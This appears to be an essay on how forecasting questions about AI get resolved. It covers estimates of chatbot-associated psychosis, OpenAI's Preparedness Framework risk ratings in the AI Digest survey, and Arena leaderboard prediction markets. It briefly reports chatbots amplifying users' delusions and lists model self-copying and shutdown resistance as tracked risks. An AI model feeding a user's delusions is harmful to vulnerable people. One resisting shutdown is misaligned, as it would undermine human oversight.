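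**An entry in a diagnostic manual** is easy to check. Psychiatrists mainly use the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM) and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. AI-associated psychosis is "not an established diagnostic entity", according to the 2026 review *The Parallel Consultation*. Adrian Preda, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Irvine, has made a preliminary proposal for a syndrome called AI-induced psychosis, which Psychiatric News covered in a special report.

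A committee could add an entry because doctors want a common label for research, which would resolve the question YES before anyone has shown what causes the illness. It seems more likely to me that the question would resolve NO even though chatbots do cause psychosis. The fifth edition of the DSM came out in 2013 and its text revision only in 2022, so a question with a deadline of a few years could resolve NO because no new edition had appeared. Doctors may also never need a new label. For example, when poor sleep sets off a manic episode in someone prone to them, doctors diagnose bipolar disorder rather than a sleep-loss disorder.

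If a question requires only a peer-reviewed "association", a lenient resolver could already answer YES, because the word is so weak. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study so far. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for notes from December 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and sorted them by hand.

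They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary things such as recipes. In the group with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the ordinary users. The researchers classified the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 AI psychosis cases, and as a "catalyst" that brought on new symptoms in someone previously healthy in three.

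The association is statistically significant, but it compares psychotic patients with each other, so it can't show whether chatbot users are more likely to become psychotic than other people. A patient also entered the main group only if a rater judged that the chatbot had worsened the illness, so the definitions already assume much of what a forecaster would want to know. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation and that their rating system has not been clinically validated. A resolver could cite the three catalyst cases to support YES or these limitations to support NO.

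News coverage would not help the resolver much. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) calls the condition "AI-induced", and Dolan's headline, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (2026), could easily be mistaken for a finding about cause.

A stricter criterion would require a study showing that chatbot users develop psychosis more often than similar people who don't use chatbots. This could still produce a false YES, since loneliness and poor sleep may lead both to heavy chatbot use and to psychosis. It could also produce a false NO, because a small effect is very hard to detect. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, and chatbot use raises that to 26. In a study of a million users, that would mean about 260 episodes a year instead of 250, but chance alone could move the count by 30.

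A chatbot company can see far more conversations than any hospital. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania".

To get the figure, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and ran a detection system on real traffic, but nobody examined the users. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's replies were acceptable. They were not judging whether the user was ill.

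The main statistical problem, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that emergencies are so rare that a system sensitive enough to catch them will also flag many people who are well. Suppose that 0.01% of 800 million weekly users, or 80,000 people, are having an emergency, and that the system catches 90% of them, or 72,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, that adds about 480,000 people. The published share would be 0.07%, and only about 13% of the people in it would be having an emergency. OpenAI has not published its error rates, so the true proportion could be much higher than 13%, or lower.

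Even a perfect detector would count people who were ill before they started using ChatGPT. A question on whether OpenAI's figure will exceed a threshold could resolve YES because more people with schizophrenia had signed up. It could resolve NO, despite real harm, if patients didn't mention their delusions to the chatbot, or if OpenAI, which has an interest in a low number, narrowed its definitions or stopped publishing. OpenAI warns that its estimates may "change materially" as its methods improve and that future measurements may not be comparable, so the criteria will almost certainly change over time.

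News reports also changed the figure's meaning. OpenAI's figure covers possible signs of psychosis or mania, and mania can occur without psychosis. The Decoder multiplied the figure by 800 million users and wrote that about 560,000 people "could show psychotic symptoms" every week. Futurism then rounded this to half a million users with "signs of AI psychosis", although OpenAI had not estimated how many people its product had made ill.

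**A finding about a named incident**

At least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, another chatbot company, were known by the end of 2025. The forensic psychiatrist Joe Pierre described them as ongoing in Psychiatric Times (2026) in April 2026. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Lee Irwin alleges that ChatGPT gave him "AI-related delusional disorder" and that he spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Alan Brooks, of Ontario, claims ChatGPT induced delusions in him although he had no earlier mental illness.

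These are claims by one side. Pierre and colleagues caution that in cases described as coming out of nowhere, a careful clinical history might reveal earlier problems that the press missed. A resolver who accepts "credible reports" could still count any of these cases, and official-looking databases don't solve the problem. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an AI incident monitor. Its entry *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026) rests on a Georgia student's allegation. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the page carries a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official view.

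A court ruling is much stronger evidence than a news story, but a court answers a different question. A civil jury in the United States usually decides what is more likely than not, based on the evidence the two sides present, and it could get the medicine wrong. Many cases settle without a finding or fail on a point of law. The evidence can also be hard to obtain. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son, whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly fed, was suing and had complained that OpenAI declined to hand over the full chats.

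If I had to choose one of the four, I would take the stricter version of the peer-reviewed criterion, even though it may resolve NO for years. The others are quicker to check but provide less evidence about whether chatbots make people ill.

### Asking people about their friends

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is by surveying his readers instead of relying on companies or hospitals. In the blog's *Open Thread 395*, he asked them to take the survey without telling them its subject, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to respond. He published the results in a 2025 post, *In Search Of AI Psychosis*.

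The survey asked whether anyone close to the respondent had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant the respondents themselves, their families, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Of 4,156 people, 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases between them. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 people in this circle, which gives

77 / (4,156 × 150) = 77 / 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

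Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

The number 150 is a guess, and halving it would double the rate. Alexander tested the method by also asking how many people in the same circle were identical twins or were called Michael. The survey gave 0.3% for twins, against a true rate of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3% in the United States. These results are surprisingly close, but people who know their friends' names may not know about their delusions. Alexander accepts that his figure covers only cases serious enough for friends to notice.

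He then sorted the descriptions. Of 66 that were clear enough to use, six did not seem psychotic at all, for example because they described someone treating an AI as a romantic partner. The other 60 fell into four groups:

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Psychotic illness before using AI | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but major risk factors | 19 |
| No known risk factors, and odd new ideas short of psychosis | 16 |
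| No known risk factors, and now fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group matches the popular fear that a chatbot will drive a healthy person mad. It makes up a tenth of the 60 cases, so Alexander put the strict rate at a tenth of the loose one, or 1 in 100,000 people a year. The Vanderbilt researchers classed a similar share of their cases, three of 28, as catalysts. The agreement is encouraging, but each share is based on a handful of people, so chance could easily have halved or doubled it.

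Who ends up in the strict group also depends on what respondents knew and mentioned. A friend who knew about Ms. A's stimulant and her self-described "magical thinking" would probably have put her among the people with risk factors, while one who knew only that she had talked to ChatGPT and been hospitalized would have put her in the strict group.

Alexander offered his numbers as an order-of-magnitude estimate because there was no other, and they are reasonable for that purpose. Hospital records are also incomplete. Only 45 psychotic patients at Vanderbilt had any chatbot use on record in more than three years, which suggests that doctors seldom asked about it or wrote it down.

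### When are 100,000 people affected?

Suppose a forecasting question asks whether AI psychosis affects at least 100,000 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive. Raicu cites this figure alongside the company's estimate. The table applies the published rates to that number. Alexander's rates cover everyone in his respondents' circles, including people who never use chatbots, so applying them to ChatGPT users assumes that the rates are the same for both groups.

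| Rate | What it counts | Among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 0.07% | Users showing possible signs in one week | 560,000 |
| Astral Codex Ten, loose, before rounding | New cases in a year | about 98,800 |
| Astral Codex Ten, loose, 1 in 10,000 | New cases in a year | 80,000 |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict, 1 in 100,000 | New cases in a year | 8,000 |

The question resolves YES under OpenAI's rate and NO, by a wide margin, under the strict rate. The loose rate gives a number just below the threshold, so the question resolves NO, but the intermediate figure of 1 in 8,000 gives exactly 100,000, which resolves it YES.

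The first row is close to what epidemiologists call prevalence, the number of people who have a condition during some period. The other rows are estimates of incidence, the number of new cases that arise in a year. When both are steady, the two are connected:

people ill at one time ≈ new cases per year × average length of illness in years

Each illness would have to last 70 years for 8,000 new cases a year to produce 560,000 people ill at one time, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. Most of the 560,000 must be false alarms, people with mania, people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT, or people whom Alexander's strict definition excludes. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people will show signs week after week.

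Bergson and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that their Vanderbilt rate of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. Their rate is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while the closest OpenAI figure, 0.01%, is a share of messages. Most ChatGPT users are not psychiatric patients, so the Vanderbilt rate can't simply be applied to all 800 million users. Doing so would give about 104,000 people and another YES.

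The definition of "affected" also needs a starting date. If everyone who has ever become ill counts, 80,000 new cases a year would reach 100,000 after 15 months, while 8,000 a year would take twelve and a half years. A forecaster could be right about how often chatbots make people ill and still do badly on this question by misjudging which number the resolver will use.

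## How dangerous OpenAI says its models are: questions settled by the company's own ratings

In late 2024, AI Digest, a website of explainers and demonstrations about AI, began a survey that asked how the technology would progress in 2025. Five of its eleven questions concerned benchmark scores, one revenue and one public concern. The other four asked how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models, so their answers depended entirely on the company. By contrast, OpenAI's weekly estimate of users in crisis was only one of several numbers that could have settled a question about AI psychosis.

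*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 responses, submitted between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, according to the research group Epoch AI, which published the final results with the organizers. They were therefore not a cross-section of the public. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

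Each of the four questions asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system with a higher "pre-mitigation score" for a particular type of risk than o1-preview, which it had released in September 2024. A pre-mitigation score rates how dangerous a model is before OpenAI adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

| Risk | o1-preview's rating | Rating needed for YES | Median forecast | What OpenAI did in 2025 | Result |
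|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Rated o3-mini Medium in January | YES |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Rated deep research Medium in February | YES |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Dropped the category in April | N/A |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) | Medium | High | 30% | Treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry in July | YES |

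### What the ratings meant

The scale came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set out how the company would watch for catastrophic risks. Its four levels were Low, Medium, High and Critical. On weapons, a Low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and a Medium model gave existing experts meaningful help with a known threat. A High model either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat.

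The persuasion levels were defined more loosely. Medium meant writing as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and High meant matching "a country-wide change agent". The clairvoyant from Howard's test could know the effect of everything a model will ever write and still not know whether the model had reached High. The survey's organizers avoided this problem by asking only what OpenAI would report.

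An internal OpenAI committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decided the ratings. It treated test results as "indicators" and weighed them to choose a level. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and expected to refine them. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below once the safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if it was rated High or below.

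Binksmith and colleagues give o1-preview's starting ratings as Low for weapons and Medium for cybersecurity, while Epoch AI gives the reverse. Epoch AI is right. In the *o1 system card*, OpenAI's report on the model's testing, the Safety Advisory Group rated o1-preview Medium for weapons and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. There would also have been no reason to ask whether a model would reach Medium for cybersecurity if o1-preview already had that rating.

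Two of the questions were easy to resolve. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the survey closed, OpenAI (2025) announced that o3-mini was its first model to reach Medium for autonomy. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, reported the first Medium rating for cybersecurity, given to deep research, a tool that investigates questions on the web. Metaculus, which hosted copies of the survey's questions, also resolved both Yes.

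OpenAI issued both ratings before 15 April, when it replaced the framework with a version that had no Low or Medium rating. If deep research had come out two months later, OpenAI could not have rated it Medium, and the organizers would have had to decide how to resolve a question based on the old ratings.

### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only two levels, High and Critical, on the grounds that the lower ones had played no operational part in the company's work. It tracks three types of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement was previously part of a broader autonomy category. OpenAI moved the rest of that category, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down, to a list of topics for further research. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list, partly because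 nobody can fully study them without access to classified information. It removed persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI also changed the definition of High. For biology and chemistry, a model now reaches High if it gives "novices" with a basic technical background enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known threat. Helping an expert develop a new threat counts only if the threat is highly dangerous, and the model is then rated Critical.

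In May, Binksmith and colleagues concluded that they could no longer resolve two of their four questions. OpenAI's reports were supposed to settle them, but the company had abolished the scale they depended on, an extreme case of criteria drift. OpenAI now tracked weapons differently and did not track persuasion at all, so both questions would end as "ambiguous".

### The weapons question: a finding or a precaution?

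In the final results, persuasion was still N/A but weapons had changed to YES. The results article briefly explains that many forecasters doubted models could give non-experts meaningful help in creating such weapons, and that they were wrong because GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar" (Epoch AI). It refers readers to the survey's page for the detailed reasoning.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published on 11 December 2025, treats GPT-5.2 as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, and that its models "remain on the cusp" of being able to. Its published test results were mixed. Every model did better than the median expert on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, but worse on questions about repairing faulty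 laboratory procedures.

OpenAI had treated earlier models the same way as GPT-5.2, starting with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, uses almost the same wording to explain that OpenAI was treating the model as High capability as a "precautionary approach", without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, made the same point to Fortune (2025). OpenAI used the same wording again for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In February, in a passage that Binksmith and colleagues quote, it had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and said it expected them to reach that point in the near future. It was still describing its models as "on the cusp" ten months later.

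So OpenAI had applied the safeguards meant for dangerous models without finding that this one was dangerous. The framework allows this because it commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, "even if a formal capability determination has not yet been made" (OpenAI).

Whether that makes the answer YES depends on how one reads the question. Taken literally, it required a pre-mitigation CBRN score, which OpenAI stopped issuing in April, and that suggests NO or N/A. If the question was whether OpenAI would find that a model had crossed the threshold, the answer is NO. If it was whether OpenAI would put a model in its High class, the answer has been YES since 17 July.

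The last reading is probably the best. The new High rating for biology and chemistry is mostly narrower than the old High rating for weapons, so a model that met the new definition would very probably have met the old one. OpenAI also tests its models with nearly all safety refusals removed, much as it did for the old pre-mitigation scores. Metaculus' policy of looking for a functional equivalent when a source disappears would support treating the two ratings as the same. Persuasion had no equivalent in the new framework, so it was consistent to annul that question and resolve the other. But this argument depends on OpenAI's label, and Epoch AI's explanation instead cites a capability that OpenAI said it had not established.

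Eli Lifland, a co-author of the survey, was in charge of the resolutions. Because he also chose the scoring method, he promised to stay anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The resolution of the weapons question therefore depended on how OpenAI rated its models and whether Lifland decided that the rating counted.

His decision made a large difference to how good the forecasters look. The survey had its own scoring rule, but the Brier score shows the effect well enough. The median forecasts of 65% on autonomy and 60% on cybersecurity, which both came out YES, earn 0.12 and 0.16. The average then depends on the weapons question:

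| Ruling on weapons | Score for the 30% forecast | Average over the questions that count |
|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| NO | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| N/A | none | 0.14 |

Under a YES ruling, the forecasters scored slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Under either of the other rulings, they scored much better. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but people do draw conclusions from them. Epoch AI calls the record on OpenAI's ratings mixed and says forecasters missed on weapons mainly because they underestimated how much language models could help with biology.

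Forecasters may well have underestimated the models. Epoch AI also cites a study in which experienced forecasters and biology experts did the same, which is better evidence than a precautionary label. But a forecaster who expected OpenAI's models to end 2025 close to the risk threshold without demonstrably crossing it would have agreed with OpenAI's December assessment and still lost points for a low forecast.

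The change of ruling also affects what the best forecast would have been. In May the organizers planned to close the weapons question as ambiguous, and YES became possible only when OpenAI used the High label in July. If the organizers would have kept to "ambiguous" had OpenAI never used the label, the question could have resolved YES or gone unanswered, but it could not have resolved NO. Anyone who understood this should have forecast 100%, whatever they thought about biology. Forecasters could not have known this in January, but an organizer who changes a ruling after seeing events can easily create such a question by accident.

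### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The framework covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and persuasion did not meet the criteria. The company also thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions (OpenAI). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

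The 2023 framework included persuasion under a similar standard for catastrophe (hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people). OpenAI had mainly changed its view of whether persuasion could do that much harm. Fortune (2025) reported in April that some critics objected in particular to the removal of persuasion, while others praised the new framework for its clearer risk categories. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that the company's recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked a release unless safeguards lowered it.

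OpenAI's later conduct is evidence against the idea that it abolished the category to avoid an embarrassing rating, although the timing fits. It kept the biology category, where it had just described its models as close to High, and three months later it applied the High label there, which meant adding safeguards. A company that only wanted to escape bad ratings would have had more reason to drop biology. Whatever the motive, the forecasters got no score.

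The stored forecasts come from two separate copies of the question on Metaculus. The survey's own copy opened on 4 December 2024 and stood at 52% in February 2025, with 11 forecasters (Metaculus). It was at 15% in the version stored in July 2026 (Metaculus). A student group at Harvard ran the other copy for eight days in February 2025, and its 10 forecasters finished at 41% (Metaculus).

None of the three stored pages shows a resolution. Both questions were due to resolve on 1 January 2026, but the survey's copy still showed a probability about six months later. That probability, 15%, is also hard to interpret. Once OpenAI had dropped the category, a High score for persuasion was almost impossible, so forecasters who returned to the question should have lowered their estimates to near zero. With so few participants, the 15% may only mean that some of them never updated their forecasts.

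The weapons question has a similar history. Its Metaculus copy stood at 40% in July 2025, with nine forecasters (Metaculus). A year later it stood at 10%, again with no resolution shown (Metaculus), although AI Digest had already counted the identically worded question as a YES.

### Three forecasts in one percentage

A forecast about a company's rating combines at least three others: whether a model will have the dangerous capability, whether the company will report it, and whether the category will still exist. Suppose for the moment that the category survives. Write *c* for the chance that some model has the capability, *r* for the chance that OpenAI rates it High if it does, and *w* for the chance that OpenAI uses the High label as a precaution if it doesn't. Then

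chance of a High rating = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *w*

Three people could all answer 30% to the weapons question for different reasons. One thinks the capability has a 30% chance of appearing and trusts OpenAI to report it accurately. Another puts the capability at 60% but expects OpenAI to admit it only half the time. The third is certain that no model will have it in 2025 but sees a 30% chance that OpenAI will report it anyway as a precaution. All three get the same score whatever happens, and an average of their answers doesn't separate their views about the capability from their views about OpenAI's reporting.

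Epoch AI read the reasons that respondents gave and found that some expected OpenAI to play down its risks. It argues that this can't fully explain the low forecast on weapons, since the same suspicion would apply to the other categories. That is fair, but underreporting is only one way in which a report can depart from the facts. Respondents may also have given too little thought to *w*, the chance that OpenAI would apply a High label without proof, as it later did.

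OpenAI has reasons both to rate a model High and to avoid doing so. A High rating costs money and annoys customers. For ChatGPT agent, it meant refusing prompts that might help someone make a bioweapon and sending suspicious requests to experts for review (Fortune). But a company would be in a far worse position if it did not give the rating and its model then helped with an attack. The April revision probably made OpenAI more willing to use the rating. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High after safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group had cautiously given both o1-preview and o3-mini the same ratings before and after safeguards. If the group had done that with a High model, OpenAI would have had to hold the model back. Under the new rules, OpenAI can release a High model once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

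The best forecast also depends on how the resolver treats a category that has been removed from the framework. Suppose a forecaster gives persuasion an 80% chance of staying in the framework and, if it stays, a 50% chance of a High rating. If the resolver treats a missing category as NO, the best forecast is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If the resolver annuls the question, the forecast is scored only when the category stays, so the best forecast is 50%. The median respondent said 40%, which fits a forecaster with these beliefs who expected a missing category to resolve NO, but also one who expected an annulment and thought a High rating was only 40% likely if the category stayed.

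### Why use company reports at all

The best reason to settle a question by OpenAI's own ratings is that the company can test versions of its models that outsiders can't. The versions it tests for dangerous capabilities are unreleased and have had little or no training to refuse requests. An outsider who tests the public product may learn only that it declines to answer. The forecasting essay *AI and Biological Risk* describes the reports by OpenAI and Anthropic as the most thorough published evaluations of biological risk, and bases its own predictions partly on the companies' thresholds.

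OpenAI's ratings are also quick to check, and they trigger stricter safeguards. This makes them the right thing to forecast if the aim is to predict when the company will impose those safeguards.

Readers go wrong when they treat the High label as a measurement. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence and for the detail of its system card. This caution is sensible safety policy, since waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. But the more cautious a company is, the less a forecaster can learn from its High label about what the model can do.

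Outsiders also have few ways to check some of what companies report. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique by the writer of the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, argues that OpenAI's standard for High security is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". That criticism is about safeguards, but the ratings are hard to check for a similar reason. OpenAI's staff run most of the tests, its Safety Advisory Group interprets them using "holistic judgment", and its leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations. Questions that are resolved by a company's announcement that it has built general intelligence will have the same problem, with more at stake.

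Separate questions could have avoided much of this. One could be whether OpenAI will apply its High safeguards to a model, with precautionary use counting as YES. Another could be whether OpenAI will state that it has evidence of the capability, or whether a named outside body will find some. A third could be whether OpenAI will still track the category at the end of the year. For biology in 2025, the answers would have been YES, NO as far as OpenAI's own evidence goes, and YES, which together are much more informative than the single YES in the survey.

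Questions still need such wording. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the company's first general-purpose model with "mitigations for High capability" in that field. To resolve a question about whether OpenAI would "report a High score" for cybersecurity, someone would again have to decide whether applying the mitigations amounts to reporting the score.

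AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run the first survey, opened another for 2026, which closed on 25 January. The AI Futures Project's summary of the new survey's subjects lists benchmark scores, revenues, "uplift" and public opinion, but not OpenAI's risk ratings.

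## Which AI model is best: markets settled by a leaderboard

Several outside organizations publish rankings of AI models by quality. A question about which model is best should be easier to resolve, if its criteria name a ranking, than a question about how dangerous OpenAI will rate its models, because OpenAI alone decides that rating.

In April 2026 the exchange Kalshi ran a market titled "What will be the top AI model this month?" One of its contracts paid out if claude-opus-4-6-thinking, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was "the top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 30 April. That was the entire published rule, which didn't specify whose ranking counted.

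*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI agent traded on Kalshi for 26 days, starting with $200. The agent saw each market's title, rules and prices. The researchers excluded the April market on which AI model is best because LMArena, Artificial Analysis and other plausible rankings can put different models first on the same day, so Kalshi's choice of ranking would decide the outcome. They contacted Kalshi about such contracts but report no reply, although one of them works at Kalshi Research. Later monthly versions do name LMArena's leaderboard, and the researchers expect such gaps in the rules to disappear as prediction markets mature.

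The longer contract terms in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* name the "LMSYS Chatbot Arena LLM leaderboard", an older name for LMArena's leaderboard. The terms are undated, so they may not have governed the April market, but they set the same 10 a.m. deadline. If they did apply, the contract was more specific than it looked, and the complaint holds only for the short rule that Kalshi showed traders. That is still a problem, because many traders will never open a separate legal document.

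### How votes become a ranking

The LMSYS research group started the leaderboard as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Arena (2026) reported in June that its users had cast more than 82 million votes.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings used in chess. A program finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. If *A* and *B* are the scores of two models, then

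chance that a voter prefers the first model = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons, and one with a 5-point lead should win 50.7%. Models within 5 points of each other are "statistically indistinguishable", according to Arena's *AutoEval scores*. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 19,000 direct comparisons. A market on the best model pays as much for a one-point lead as for a 100-point lead, so chance can decide a resolution that looks like a clear win.

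The votes record which answer people liked. They don't measure how often a model hallucinates, which separate leaderboards track. Voters may also favor answers that are long or neatly formatted, so Arena offers "style control", a statistical adjustment that tries to remove the effect of length and formatting. Switching it on or off can change which model comes first. The company has published its ranking code, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the adjustment as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model.

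### One leaderboard, several winners

Polymarket ran two markets on which company would own the model with the highest leaderboard score at noon on 30 November 2025. The market for the "best" model used scores with style control off, according to a copy of the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* The market for the "top" model used scores with style control on, which was the default (Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?*). The two markets could therefore have resolved to different companies. Kalshi's terms for its own top-model market don't mention style control.

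The platforms also treat ties differently. Kalshi uses a column called "Rank (UB)", in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. Models with close scores will therefore often tie. If one model scores 1,500 and another 1,496, each give or take 6 points, the margins overlap and both can rank first.

If xAI's best model tied with one of Google's for first place, the Polymarket market copied in Orrery's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* would resolve YES. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, the terms for a similar market, doesn't count a tie. The same forecast of xAI's prospects could therefore justify very different prices on the two exchanges.

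| Market | What decides it | What happens in a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, top model on a given date | Rank | Higher score wins, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Kalshi, company reaches first place before a given date | Rank on any day | Doesn't count |
| Polymarket, company reaches first place by 31 December 2026 | Rank, style control off | Counts |
| Polymarket, company with the best model on 30 November 2025 | Score, style control off | First company in alphabetical order wins |
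| Polymarket, best model on 1 May 2026 | Rank, style control off | Higher unrounded score wins, then alphabetical order |

The alphabetical rule favors Google over xAI. In a market on individual models, copied in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17 style control off*, it favored claude-opus-4-6 over claude-opus-4-6-thinking. Two weeks later, Polymarket was comparing unrounded scores before using alphabetical order (Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1*). This is an improvement because a difference of a fraction of a point at least comes from the votes, but it is far smaller than the margin of error.

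Traders can't always be sure which tie rule applies. Two copies of Polymarket's rules for the end of June 2026 differ. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* breaks any tied score by alphabetical order, while Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* uses alphabetical order only when the models have the same exact score. Polymarket may have edited the rules between the two copies, or one copy may be wrong.

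People who read only the odds see little of this. In December 2025, The Deep View's *Prediction markets* told newsletter readers that Google was the favorite to have the "best AI model" by the end of March, with a 74% chance on Polymarket. Traders were estimating the chance that one of Google's models would rank first on one leaderboard at the time of the check.

### When a new model arrives

A model can't win until it is on the leaderboard. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a public model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before Arena lists it. A company that releases a much better model two days before a market's deadline could therefore lose. Anyone forecasting the "best model at the end of June" also has to forecast when models will be released and how quickly they will collect votes.

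After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so a new model can easily lead or trail by luck. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes research that found Bradley–Terry rankings accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Arena says it reweights the votes, which keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. Even with reweighting, a score from 1,000 votes is much noisier than one from 50,000.

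Companies can also have several entries. If luck decides the order of three equally good models, a company with two of them has a two-in-three chance of ranking first. Arena lists some models separately at different effort settings, and on 13 October 2026 it added eight entries to its search leaderboard, four of them from OpenAI's GPT-6 family (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026)). In Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?*, which used the text leaderboard, traders split almost entirely between the "high" and "max" settings of Claude Opus 5.

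Arena also lets developers test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results privately. A developer can then release the highest-scoring variant, which may only have been the luckiest. Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. These votes should remove most of the effect of luck, but a market's deadline can pass before they arrive.

On 30 July 2026, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which uses a program trained on past votes to predict how people would vote on a new model. It produces a score in under an hour. For models released after April 2026, Arena found a correlation above 0.98 between AutoEval's rankings and those from human votes. When the true gap between two models was over 10 points, the program picked the better one more than 90% of the time, but close markets are decided by smaller gaps. Polymarket sensibly excluded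 AutoEval scores from its August market, but someone who wrote a question about "the top model on Arena" in early July could not have known that the leaderboard would soon include predicted votes.

### Who decides when traders disagree

A search in December 2026 found no well-documented dispute over a market on the best AI model. Disputes over markets on other subjects show what would happen if one arose.

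On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, money they can lose if the proposal is wrong. Others then have between two hours and two days to challenge it, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). If nobody does, the outcome is final. A challenger must also put up money. The challenge can lead to a new proposal, and if the disagreement continues, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on the answer. Votes count in proportion to the tokens staked and stay hidden until everyone has voted. The process takes two to four days, and UMA takes tokens from voters it deems incorrect.

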